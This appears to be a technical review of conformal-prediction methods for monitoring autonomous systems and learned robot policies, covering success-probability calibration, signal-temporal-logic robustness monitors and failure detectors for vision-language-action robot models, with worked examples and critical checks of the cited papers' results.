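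Conformal binning sorts runs into bins of similar situations and uses the recorded outcomes in each bin as the forecast for every new run in that bin. It surrounds this forecast with a band of distributions that is guaranteed to contain one that is correct, for any target range, on average over the runs that receive the band. With 99 recorded runs in a bin, the band is only 0.01 thick. But the guarantee also holds with a single bin for all situations, which again gives every run the same uninformative forecast.

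The other method, conformal isotonic distributional regression, orders the runs, for instance by predicted duration, and fits probabilities that can only fall as the predicted duration rises. Its guarantee includes threshold calibration and holds even if the true probabilities do not follow this order. The thickness of its band depends on how many similar runs the log contains. In a simulated example with 512 points, the band could be as thick as 1 at the edge of the data, which allows any probability. Allen and colleagues suggest showing users the thickness as a three-level warning.

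If the goal never changes, the engineer can label each recorded run a success or a failure. The isotonic method then becomes the older Venn–Abers predictor, which returns two probabilities of success, one calculated as if the new run fails and the other as if it succeeds. A wide gap between them means the log contains too little evidence.

### Checking at every step

An autonomy contract also involves repeated checks, and good calibration at each step does not limit the number of false alarms over a whole run. Suppose a task has 18 steps and 10% of runs fail. At each step, a forecaster gives a 0.5 probability of success to half of the failing runs and to one in 18 of the successful runs, choosing different successful runs each time. It gives all other runs 0.94. Both forecasts are calibrated, because the first group contains equal numbers of failing and successful runs (each 5% of all runs),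 and 85 of every 90 runs in the second group succeed. But if an alarm goes off whenever the forecast is below 0.9, every successful run sets off a false alarm at some point.

The true probabilities could not behave like this. If a run starts with a 90% probability of success, the chance that this probability ever drops to 50% or lower is at most 0.1/0.5, or 20%. This follows from Ville's inequality, a standard result about quantities whose expected next value equals their present one. Guyer and Dietterich guarantee calibration only for single time steps, and list a guarantee for all steps together as future work.

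### Safety chances from camera images

So far the system has known its state, such as the number of units on each side, but a car that steers from camera images has only pixels. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use such a system's recent images and actions to predict the probability that it will be safe k steps ahead. They studied a simulated racing car that must stay on the track, a simulated cart that must keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and Donkey Cars, small physical cars that must stay in the right-hand lane. For the racing car, they collected 240,000 training samples and 60,000 each for calibration, validation and testing. Labelling the more than 10,000 images needed for the Donkey Car study took between five and ten hours.

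Mao and colleagues compare monolithic predictors, which compute a probability directly from images, with composite predictors, which first forecast the future scene and then evaluate its safety. They conclude that the composite design is better for long horizons. At the longest horizon, though, the best composite predictor was more accurate only for the racing car and tied with a plain convolutional network in the other two tasks.

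To calibrate the raw probabilities, they tried several standard methods on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest calibration error. These are the results for the plain convolutional network:

| Task | Steps ahead | Calibration error, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 0.072, 0.008 | 0.227, 0.131 |
| Racing car | 180 | 0.139, 0.009 | 0.240, 0.127 |
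| Donkey Car | 30 | 0.066, 0.029 | 0.130, 0.108 |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 0.280, 0.075 | 0.268, 0.216 |

Calibration clearly helped, but the Brier scores are less impressive. If a share q of cases are safe, always forecasting q gives a Brier score of q(1 − q). The calibrated Donkey Car forecasts for 90 steps ahead beat that constant forecast only if between 32% and 68% of the test cases were safe. The network's yes-or-no predictions for the racing car were also poor at 180 steps. It labelled 54% of unsafe cases as safe, although its probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.009.

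The cart-pole figures may be unreliable. At 30 steps, the uncalibrated network has a reported calibration error of 0.739 and a Brier score of 0.190. Under the definitions Mao and colleagues give, a Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the calibration error, which is 0.546 here, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong or follow a different definition.

Mao and colleagues also attach an error bound to each probability. They sort the validation forecasts into bins of equal size, draw many random samples from each bin, and record each sample's difference between the average forecast and the share of safe cases. Conformal prediction turns these differences into a bound that should hold 95% of the time. On test data, the bounds contained the actual error in 96.2% of cases for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart pole and 98.5% for the Donkey Car. The bounds averaged 0.092, 0.041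 and 0.063 respectively.

The theorem applies to averages over samples redrawn from the same validation bin, so only the results on test data are evidence that the bounds hold for new drives. The bounds do not apply to single images. If half the images in a bin come from situations with a 100% chance of safety and half from situations with a 60% chance, a forecast of 0.80 ± 0.09 is correct for the bin's average but wrong for every image in it. The bounds are also wide for an autonomy contract with a threshold of 0.99, because even the smallest average bound, 0.041, is about four times the risk of failure the user has agreed to accept.

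## Can a monitor predict that a safety rule will be broken?

A probability of success does not measure the margin of success. If a robot has to stay 2 metres away from pedestrians, passing one at 2.1 metres and passing one at 6 metres both count as successes, although a small steering error could have turned the closer pass into a failure. An ordinary monitor checks only what has already happened, but a predictive monitor can forecast this margin while the robot is moving. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) defines predictive monitoring as detecting violations of a rule before they happen, which gives the system time to switch to a fail-safe mode.

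### Turning a rule into a number

Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time. "Stay at least 2 metres from every obstacle for the next 10 seconds" becomes

G_[0,10] (d ≥ 2),

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres and G means "at every moment in this period". STL robustness is a signed number that measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates the rule. For this rule, we subtract 2 from the distance at each moment and take the smallest result:

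| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Distance − 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The robustness is 0.7, so the robot could have been up to 0.7 metres closer to the obstacles throughout without breaking the rule. If it had passed an obstacle at 1.6 metres, the robustness would be −0.4, however far away it stayed the rest of the time.

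Longer rules follow the same pattern. "Always" and "and" take the smallest value, "eventually" and "or" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. A rule can also mix quantities. For example, Cairoli and colleagues monitor a heated tank whose liquid must stay between two levels and below a certain temperature. The rule's robustness is the smaller of a margin in metres and a margin in degrees, so its size depends on the units, but its sign does not.

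A monitor forecasts an interval for the robustness of the run ahead. If the interval is entirely above zero, such as 0.2 to 1.5 metres, the monitor predicts that the robot will keep the rule, and if it is entirely below zero, that the robot will break it. An interval that crosses zero, such as −0.4 to 0.9 metres, means either could happen.

If a run receives a "safe" verdict and then breaks the rule, its actual robustness lies outside its prediction interval. With a marginal guarantee, this happens in at most a share δ of all runs. The share can be higher among the runs that are judged safe. If half of all runs are judged safe, up to 2δ of those runs could break the rule, which is one in five for δ = 0.1.

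### Calibrating the robustness or the states

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to calibrate a monitor. Both start with a neural network that predicts the system's future states from its recent ones.

The direct algorithm calculates the robustness of the predicted trajectory and calibrates that number. Each calibration run gets the score

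predicted robustness − actual robustness,

which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic. Let C be the score that the usual rank formula selects. The actual robustness of a new run is then at least the predicted robustness minus C, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the distances in the table above were a forecast and C were 0.5 metres, the lower bound would be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 metres, and the monitor would give a "safe" verdict.

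The indirect algorithm calibrates the predicted positions first. It uses the Bonferroni correction to draw a circle around each future position. It then calculates the robustness for the worst position in every circle. If the obstacles stand still, a circle of radius 0.8 metres can reduce the distance to an obstacle by at most 0.8 metres:

| Time (s) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
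| Predicted distance − 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Radius of the circle | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Worst case | 2.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The lower bound is −0.1, so the monitor does not declare the robot safe. However, the table now shows that the possible violation is at second 6, which a planner could use to change the route. The engineer can also reuse the circles for a different rule with the same horizon, whereas the direct algorithm needs a new C for every rule. Neither algorithm requires retraining the network.

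Lindemann and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated F-16 fighter that must pull up to avoid hitting the ground. The rule was to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. They set δ to 0.05 and used 5,680 calibration runs and 100 test runs. The direct lower bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs, and with both algorithms, no run with a "safe" verdict broke the rule. That last result is weak evidence on its own, since a monitor that never gives a "safe" verdict would also achieve it.

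The indirect algorithm gave more cautious bounds. With 200 steps, the miss rate at each step is 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the rank formula selects the largest calibration error at every step.

The other test was a simulated car in a long left turn, steered by one of two learned controllers. Because the simulator runs in real time, Lindemann and colleagues collected only 200 calibration runs for each controller, too few for the indirect algorithm. The "lane" rule limits how far the car may be from the centre of the lane after the first 10 seconds. The "recovery" rule requires that the car, after straying more than 1.25 from the centre, soon returns and stays close for five seconds. The results of the direct algorithm, again with δ = 0.05, were:

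| Controller | Rule | Lower bound held | "Safe" verdict, then a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by imitation | Lane | 95 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Learned by imitation | Recovery | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Control barrier function | Lane | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Control barrier function | Recovery | 92 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The measured coverage of 92% is no cause for concern. With 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, so a result three points below the target is common.

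Each C applies to only one moment in a run, such as step 230 for the F-16. A monitor that reports throughout a flight needs a separate C for each reporting time, and the chance of at least one wrong verdict grows with the number of reports. C is also the same for every run at a given moment, whether the aircraft is flying level or diving.

### Quantitative predictive monitoring

Quantitative predictive monitoring (QPM), which Cairoli and colleagues introduced in 2022, adapts the interval to the current state by applying conformalized quantile regression to the robustness. It has four steps:

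1. Sample many states and simulate 50 trajectories from each. Calculate the robustness of every trajectory.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the 0.05-quantile, the median and the 0.95-quantile of the robustness from the state.
3. Calculate the correction Q from separate calibration states, also with 50 trajectories each.
4. While the system operates, feed its current state to the network and move both ends of the predicted interval by Q.

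Only the last step happens at run time, and it takes microseconds. In the 2025 extension of the method, Cairoli and colleagues report that training the network beforehand took 30 minutes to 6 hours. Simulating the data took half an hour for a building with two heated rooms and around 20 hours for one with eight. The method needs a new network for each new rule, whereas the algorithms of Lindemann and colleagues do not. It also needs a simulator, because it runs 50 trajectories from the same state.

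The 2025 experiments cover automated anaesthesia, the heated tank, buildings with two to eight rooms, networks of two to six genes, and groups of three or four moving agents that must not collide. One agent in each group is an adversary. With δ = 0.1, the calibrated intervals were about 20% wider on average than the range that contained 90% of the simulated outcomes.

### When failures are rare

If a robot breaks its rule in at most 10% of runs, a monitor can miss every failure and still satisfy a marginal 90% guarantee. Cairoli and colleagues therefore calibrate separately by the sign of the outcome, computing one correction, Q₊, from runs that kept the rule and another, Q₋, from runs that broke it.

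Nobody knows in advance which correction will apply, so the monitor uses both. For example, the network might predict 0.3 to 1.5 metres, with Q₊ = 0.1 and Q₋ = 0.9. Q₋ is large because the network tends to predict outcomes that are too safe for runs that end in a violation.

- Widening by 0.1 and keeping only the positive part gives 0.2 to 1.6.
- Widening by 0.9 and keeping only the negative part gives −0.6 to 0.

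The forecast consists of both pieces, and the verdict changes from "safe" to "uncertain". This method guarantees that the forecast contains the robustness of at least 90% of the runs that break the rule. Those runs have negative robustness, so at most 10% of violations can follow a "safe" verdict. This guarantee is more useful to an operator than 90% coverage over all runs.

However, the monitor also labels many safe states "uncertain". When the calibration set contains very few failures, Q₋ can be huge or infinite. For one gene in the four-gene network, the average interval was infinite and the monitor labelled every test state "uncertain", although ordinary calibration had classified them all correctly.

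### Calibrating with the nearest neighbours

The 2025 paper also adapts the correction to the current state. It is a form of the localized calibration described earlier, and uses only the scores from the ten calibration states nearest to the current one. Cairoli and colleagues state the resulting guarantee as

P( robustness is in the interval | s_0 = s ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a particular state s, which is an exact input-conditional guarantee. No useful method can provide this without assumptions, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, where they call the coverage "quasi-conditional" and say it applies within a neighbourhood.

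On a dry road with one icy patch, the ten calibration states nearest the ice may all be on dry asphalt. Their scores would then be small, and the correction would be too small for the ice. Coverage there could be close to zero, and no one could tell from the ten scores.

In the experiments, coverage varied less from state to state than with ordinary calibration, but the average over all states sometimes missed the target. For one room in the four-room building, it was 87.9%, compared with 90.7% for ordinary calibration. The method also has to find the neighbours and calculate a new correction for each forecast, so part of the calibration has to happen while the system is running.

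### How often the verdicts were wrong

Cairoli and colleagues checked the verdicts against their 500 simulated runs from each test state. They called a state safe if more than 95% of these runs kept the rule, unsafe if fewer than 5% did, and risky otherwise. A "false safe" verdict means the monitor forecast an interval above zero for a state that was risky or unsafe. An "uncertain" verdict counts against the monitor only if the state was safe or unsafe rather than risky.

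The table gives both kinds of error as percentages of test states, with the false safe verdicts first:

| System | Ordinary calibration | By outcome sign | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 3.5 / 0 | 0 / 6.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 |
| Heated tank | 0 / 1.0 | 0 / 1.0 | 0 / 1.0 |
| Four rooms, room 2 | 3.8 / 0.3 | 0 / 27.3 | 3.3 / 0 |
| Eight rooms, room 1 | 0 / 31.8 | 0 / 31.8 | 12.8 / 25.0 |
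| Three agents, distance | 4.0 / 27.0 | 0.5 / 60.0 | 5.5 / 26.0 |
| Four agents, distance | 2.5 / 73.5 | 0 / 78.5 | 2.5 / 59.5 |

In their summary, Cairoli and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of verdicts were wrong in every configuration and around 30% were uncertain in the most complex cases. That holds for most of the experiments, but their detailed results include higher figures. With ordinary calibration, false safe verdicts reached 5.5% for one room in the two-room building, and uncertain verdicts reached 73.5% with four agents.

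They attribute the uncertain verdicts to states on the verge of violating the rule, where one end of the true range is very close to zero. This explanation fits the eight-room building, where the predicted intervals for room 1 were only 4% wider than the simulated range. But it cannot fully explain the uncertain verdicts for the four agents, whose predicted intervals were 3.6 times as wide as the simulated range. That monitor received the agents' positions but not their velocities, so it could not distinguish agents approaching each other from agents moving apart.

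Room 1 also shows that good coverage does not ensure accurate verdicts. Ordinary and nearest-neighbour calibration had almost the same coverage there (90.6% and 90.5%), and their average widths differed by no more than 0.3%, but ordinary calibration gave no false safe verdicts and nearest-neighbour calibration gave 12.8%. When the lower end of the true range is just below zero, a tiny error in the predicted lower end can change the verdict but hardly affect the coverage. Many of these mistakes may therefore have occurred in states where the chance of a violation was only slightly above 5%. An engineer who intends to act on the verdicts should measure their error rates directly.

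### Combining two monitors

An engineer who has one monitor for pedestrians and another for cyclists may want to check both rules together. Cairoli and colleagues propose two ways to do this without training a new network. The simpler one takes the union of the two monitors' intervals, which contains every value in at least one of them. According to their proposition, if each interval has coverage of at least 1 − δ, the union contains the robustness of the combined rule with probability at least 1 − δ.

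The union of two monitors' 90% prediction intervals may contain the robustness of the combined rule in fewer than 90% of runs. Suppose one monitor tracks a pedestrian rule and the other a cyclist rule, and both forecast a robustness of 0.5 to 3 metres with 90% coverage. In 10% of runs, a pedestrian steps out and the robustness of the pedestrian rule is −1 metre. In a different 10% of runs, the same thing happens with a cyclist and the cyclist rule. The robustness of the combined rule is the smaller of the two values, so it is −1 metre in 20% of runs. The union of the intervals is still 0.5 to 3 metres, so its coverage is 80%.

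The mistake is in the first line of the proof, in Appendix B of the 2025 paper. Let U be the union, and R₁ and R₂ the two robustness values. The proof begins with

P( min(R₁, R₂) ∈ U ) = P( R₁ ∈ U ) + P( R₂ ∈ U ) − P( R₁ ∈ U and R₂ ∈ U ).

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one value is in U, but the left-hand side is the probability that the smaller value is in U. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 1, while the left-hand side is 0.8.

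The union guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2δ, because U contains the smaller value whenever it contains both. An engineer who needs 1 − δ can calibrate each monitor with a miss rate of δ/2. The problem did not show up in the experiments, where the union of ordinary intervals had coverage between 90% and 95% for every pair of rooms or genes. This is presumably because the union is wide and a miss matters only for the room or gene with the smaller robustness.

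The other method forms an interval from the smaller of the two predicted lower ends and the smaller of the two predicted upper ends, then calibrates it on runs labelled with the combined robustness. It has the ordinary marginal guarantee, since conformal prediction works with any predictor. On average, its intervals were 4% wider than the simulated range, compared with 14% for the union.

Once again, the verdicts could be much worse than the coverage. For two rooms in the eight-room building, the recalibrated intervals had 90.3% coverage, but 31.6% of the verdicts were false safe. (A few rows in the results for combined rules are exact copies of rows for other pairs or buildings, so individual figures need some caution.)

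### Fifty trajectories from each state

The guarantee behind QPM requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, but strictly speaking they are not. Each calibration run shares its starting state with 49 others, while the new run starts from a state of its own, so swapping the new run with a calibration run would change which runs share a starting state.

In the extreme case, the score depends only on the starting state. With 1,000 calibration states, the 50,000 scores consist of 1,000 different values, each repeated 50 times. For δ = 0.1, the rank formula selects the 45,001st smallest score, which is the 901st smallest of the different values. A new state's score is no larger than this with probability 901/1,001, or 90.01%, so the average coverage still meets the 90% target. With only five calibration states, the formula selects the largest of the five values. The average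 coverage is then 5/6, or 83%, and running more trajectories from each state would not raise it.

The effect on a single calibration set is larger. In the extreme case, where only 1,000 of the 50,000 scores are independent, the 99% range for the true coverage widens from the calculated 89.6–90.3% to about 87–92%. Nearest-neighbour calibration would be affected more, because its correction would depend on only ten different values.

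An engineer can restore exchangeability by keeping one randomly chosen run from each calibration state. The 50 runs per state are still useful for training the network.

QPM's guarantee applies to states sampled independently, but a working monitor evaluates successive states from the same run. When Cairoli and colleagues applied QPM to simulated runs of 20 steps, the intervals followed the robustness well but were sometimes slightly too narrow or too wide. They attribute these errors to the difference between calibration and use, which other monitors address by allowing for a limited amount of distribution shift.

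### One interval for each manoeuvre

A car approaching a crossroads may turn left, go straight on or make an illegal right turn into a one-way street. The robustness is positive for the two legal manoeuvres and negative for the right turn. A single interval that covers all three includes zero, so the verdict is "uncertain" even though each manoeuvre clearly obeys or breaks the rule.

GenQPM, the method in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, gives a separate interval for each manoeuvre. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into plausible future trajectories from the current state, and a classifier sorts these by manoeuvre. For each manoeuvre, GenQPM takes the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of the robustness and corrects them using only the calibration runs with that manoeuvre. This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − δ among the runs of each manoeuvre.

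The diffusion model learns how the system moves, without reference to any rule, so an engineer can monitor a new rule without retraining the model. The engineer only needs to recalculate the trajectories' robustness and the corrections. The generated trajectories also show what a predicted violation might look like, but the guarantee covers only the robustness values, not whether the trajectories are realistic.

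The experiments used δ = 0.1 and compared GenQPM with a version that ignores the manoeuvres. The width for GenQPM is the total length covered by its intervals:

| Scenario | Width, one interval | Width, GenQPM | Coverage for each manoeuvre (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that settles at one of three levels | 23.2 | 10.8 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.4 | 7.4 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 |
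| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 |
| Crossroads, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 |
| Robot among obstacles | 1.1 | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 |

GenQPM roughly halved the width of the prediction intervals when the manoeuvres led to clearly different outcomes. It always identified the illegal right turn. Every manoeuvre kept a safe distance from another car, so for distance there was no gap between good and bad outcomes to remove. Guaranteeing coverage for each manoeuvre made the distance intervals 18% wider, but they still showed which manoeuvre left the largest margin.

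The robot among obstacles had four types of route but rarely took two of them. These two had so few generated trajectories and calibration runs that some intervals became infinite. They also had the lowest coverage in that scenario, at 86.2% and 88.0%. The paper describes the coverage as always meeting the target, but these two figures and the 86.6% at the crossroads are below it. Chance could explain the shortfall on the two rare routes, since they had so few runs.

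The manoeuvre labels in these tests were exact. When a neural network learned the labels from data instead, the interval widths hardly changed. However, the guarantee then applies to the manoeuvres as the network labels them. If the network mistakes some right turns for going straight on, the interval for "straight on" will include some outcomes of right turns.

A planner might use the separate intervals to choose the manoeuvre with the largest margin, but the guarantee does not automatically cover that use. The calibration runs for a left turn come from situations in which the car turned left without using the intervals to decide, perhaps mostly when the road was clear. If the planner starts choosing left turns in heavy traffic because their interval shows the largest margin, the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs.

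## Do these methods catch failures of learned robot policies?

The monitors described so far need measured quantities, such as positions or temperatures, and a rule that turns a trajectory into a number. A robot arm that tidies a kitchen may lack both. Its policy is often a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "place the carrot in the bowl", and outputs arm movements. For a single task, engineers also use smaller generative policies, which draw each movement from a learned distribution. Both learn by imitating human demonstrations, so the task has no reward to forecast.

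These policies fail often. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80–90% for VLA models on tasks they were trained on and 30–60% on new ones. Yet an engineer may have few recorded failures to learn from. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that a robot can fail in too many ways to collect examples of each.

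Monitors for learned robot policies usually forecast only whether the run will fail. At each step, a monitor computes a failure score from the policy's inputs, outputs or internal activity, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

### Three ways to score a run

Römer and colleagues use two scores, neither of which requires recorded failures. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A small network learns from images of successful runs to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed, random weights. Its errors are small on similar images and larger on unfamiliar ones.

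The second score measures the policy's uncertainty about how to move. At each decision, the policy generates between 30 and 256 alternative movement sequences, and the score is the entropy of the predicted hand positions, which is high when they scatter over many small cells of space. Variance can be misleading here because it is high when a policy has two clear plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. The predicted positions then form two tight clusters, which have low entropy however far apart they are. The monitor raises an alarm only if both scores, summed over recent steps, exceed their thresholds, because policies can work in some unfamiliar scenes.

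Gu and colleagues train a small network on the internal features of a VLA model, taken from both successful and failed runs of several tasks. The network adds less than a millisecond per step. However, the training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this. Its main training objective only requires the highest failure score in a failed run to exceed the highest in a successful one. A second objective separates the scores before and after the sharpest rise in each failed run.

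### Building the threshold band

All three monitors calibrate their thresholds on successful runs only. The threshold varies over time because a score that is normal in the middle of a task may be alarming at the start. The construction follows SBox, applied to the failure score s_t. The threshold at each step is μ_t + hσ_t, where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and typical spread of the scores in a first group of successful runs (30% of them in Park and colleagues' version), and h is a multiplier calibrated on a second group.

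Park and colleagues' method differs from SBox in two ways. It counts only upward deviations, because a low score is no cause for alarm, and it replaces the standard deviation with the largest deviation from the mean, after excluding outlying runs.

Suppose the mean score is 0.10 early in the task, 0.20 in the middle and 0.30 late, with spreads of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. If h is 2, the thresholds are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. A score of 0.25 sets off an alarm early in the task but not later.

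This assumes that successful runs follow a similar timetable. Römer and colleagues warn that a robot that grasps an object only on its second attempt will fall behind this timetable, which can cause a false alarm.

### What the band guarantees

If a new successful run is exchangeable with the successful calibration runs, then

P( s_t > μ_t + hσ_t at some step t | the run succeeds ) ≤ δ.

Here δ is the permitted false alarm rate, the share of successful runs that the monitor may wrongly flag. The guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. Römer and colleagues say this, and add that such a limit would require failure data.

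Suppose that 80 of 100 runs succeed and 20 fail. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee allows about eight false alarms, and both of these monitors comply:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs flagged (of 80) | 8 | 8 |
| Failed runs flagged (of 20) | 18 | 2 |
| Failed runs missed (of 20) | 2 | 18 |
| Alarms that were right | 18 of 26 | 2 of 10 |

Monitor B does no better than flagging a random tenth of runs. Gu and colleagues write that when a score leaves the band, one can declare a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − δ. Only 20% of monitor B's alarms are right, though a user might take this phrase to mean that 90% are.

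Small calibration sets weaken even the guarantee on false alarms. Römer and colleagues calibrated with 10 successful runs for each of their two real-robot tasks and averaged their results over values of δ from 0.01 to 0.10. At least one run must go into the first group, which leaves at most nine to set the width, so the lowest false alarm rate the band can guarantee is 0.10. They also trained the unfamiliarity score on the calibration runs, although they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs.

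### How many failures the alarms caught

Römer and colleagues tested their monitor on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). To provoke failures, many test runs had changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size. Averaged over the five tasks, the results depended heavily on the type of threshold:

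| Threshold | Failures flagged | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each step, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Constant, with the same guarantee | 59% | 13% | 45% |

The paper's main results use the first threshold, which catches the most failures and gives the earliest alarms but interrupts about one successful run in three. For the T-shaped object, it flagged 98% of failures and 56% of successes. For the pretzel, it flagged every failure and 30% of successes, but there were only ten of each. Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and the number of recent steps based on how well they worked on these same tasks, so results on a new task would probably be somewhat worse.

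The two guaranteed thresholds still gave more false alarms than the 1–10% they were set to allow. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the changed conditions in the test runs, because the guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration. They suggest that separate training runs and a larger calibration set might help.

### Tasks missing from calibration

A household robot will receive instructions missing from the calibration set, so Gu and colleagues kept some tasks out of both training and calibration. They held out three of the ten tasks in LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of long household tasks, and one of every four in another simulator. They also tested a real Franka arm on 13 tasks, three of them held out, and recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each task.

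Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. In simulation, the two versions of their monitor averaged 81–82% on familiar tasks and 77–78% on held-out ones. The best other method they tested reached 74% on the held-out tasks. This measure shows how well the scores separate failures from successes, but it doesn't depend on any threshold, so it is weak evidence of how well the calibrated alarm works.

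Park and colleagues compared calibrated alarms, again with successful runs of familiar tasks as the calibration set. They tested three VLA models (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) on LIBERO-10, on a second simulated benchmark called VLABench, and on a real xArm 6 robot with eight tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone, for δ between 0.15 and 0.25. The figures for Gu and colleagues are for the simpler of their two networks, which was usually the more accurate:

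| Tasks and policy | Gu and colleagues, familiar | Park and colleagues, familiar | Gu and colleagues, held out | Park and colleagues, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 82.3% | 85.2% | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| LIBERO-10, π0 | 87.0% | 88.5% | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| VLABench, π0.5 | 78.8% | 85.6% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| Real robot, cubes, π0.5 | 99.2% | 96.6% | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| Real robot, kitchen, π0.5 | 78.4% | 96.8% | 87.8% | 97.2% |

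The rates of missed failures and false alarms add up to twice the gap between balanced accuracy and 100%. They total 5.6 percentage points for the held-out kitchen tasks and 57 for the held-out VLABench tasks. If the VLABench monitor wrongly flagged 20% of successes, it also missed about 37% of failures. The real-robot figures are based on few failures, because only about 15 of the 40 runs of each held-out task failed.

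No guarantee covers the results on held-out tasks, because runs of a new task are not exchangeable with runs of familiar ones. Park and colleagues say exchangeability holds "approximately", and in their simulations successful runs had similarly low scores on familiar and new tasks.

Harder changes to the scene and task gave worse results. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the monitor of Gu and colleagues on a real Franka arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and new tasks. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of failures flagged with the share of alarms that were right. With the π0 policy, the monitor scored 0.41, averaged over false alarm targets from 10% to 90%. An alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the runs failed.

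Rajaprakash and colleagues then added runs with deliberate changes, such as extra objects and reworded instructions, to both training and calibration. This raised the score to 0.54, still below the constant alarm's score. With another policy, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the constant alarm's 0.77. They note that the added runs do not restore the conformal guarantee.

### How early the alarms came

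An alarm 30% of the way through the time limit is too late if the robot dropped the plate at 20%, so Park and colleagues measured alarm times against the start of the failure. To find that start, they used the language model GPT-5.2 to mark the first irreversible or clearly unrecoverable mistake in each recorded video. Four researchers checked 76 of these videos and agreed with the model's mark in 91% of their ratings.

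On LIBERO-10, their monitor raised the alarm before the marked start of the failure by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length, or about one to five seconds in a one-minute run. This may be enough time to stop the arm, but hardly enough for a person in another room to step in. On held-out tasks with OpenVLA, the simpler network of Gu and colleagues raised its alarms late, by an average of 27% of the run's length. Its score adds up over the steps, which Park and colleagues think pushes the alarm towards the end of the run. Römer and colleagues saw a similar delay when they summed another monitor's scores over the whole run. The sums identified failed runs mostly because those runs lasted longer.

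These averages leave out failures the monitor missed. They also count an alarm at any point in a failed run as a detection, so some "early" alarms may have been false alarms in runs that later failed for an unrelated reason.

### A guarantee on missed failures

An engineer who wants to limit missed failures has to calibrate on failed runs, as Cairoli and colleagues did with runs that broke a rule. With any of the failure scores above, the engineer could take 99 failed runs that played no part in training, record the peak score of each, and set a constant threshold at the fifth smallest peak. By the usual rank argument, a new failed run would stay below the threshold with probability at most 5/100. Gu and colleagues recorded 390 failures on their real robot, so they could have set aside enough for this.

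Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, developed a method for when failures are scarcer. A person watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The monitor stores the state at that moment and later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a distance r of a stored state. To choose r, it measures the distance from each of the N stored states to its nearest neighbour among the others and applies the usual rank formula to these distances. Feldman and colleagues proved that the stored states can serve for both purposes, so none have to be held back for calibration. The result is

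P( no alarm during the run | the run becomes unsafe ) ≤ δ,

where δ now limits the share of failures missed.

The method was tested on a simulated quadcopter whose controller did not know where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 recorded crashes and δ = 0.2, the guarantee allows about 10% of all flights to crash without warning (0.2 × 0.52). None of 50 test flights crashed when the quadcopter was set to stop at the first alarm, though the alarm went off often.

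The usual minimum size of a calibration set now applies to the number of failures, so 25 crashes can guarantee a miss rate of 3.8% at best, and guaranteeing 1% requires 99 crashes. A policy that fails in one run out of 20 would need about 2,000 runs to produce 99 crashes, and someone has to watch or label those runs.

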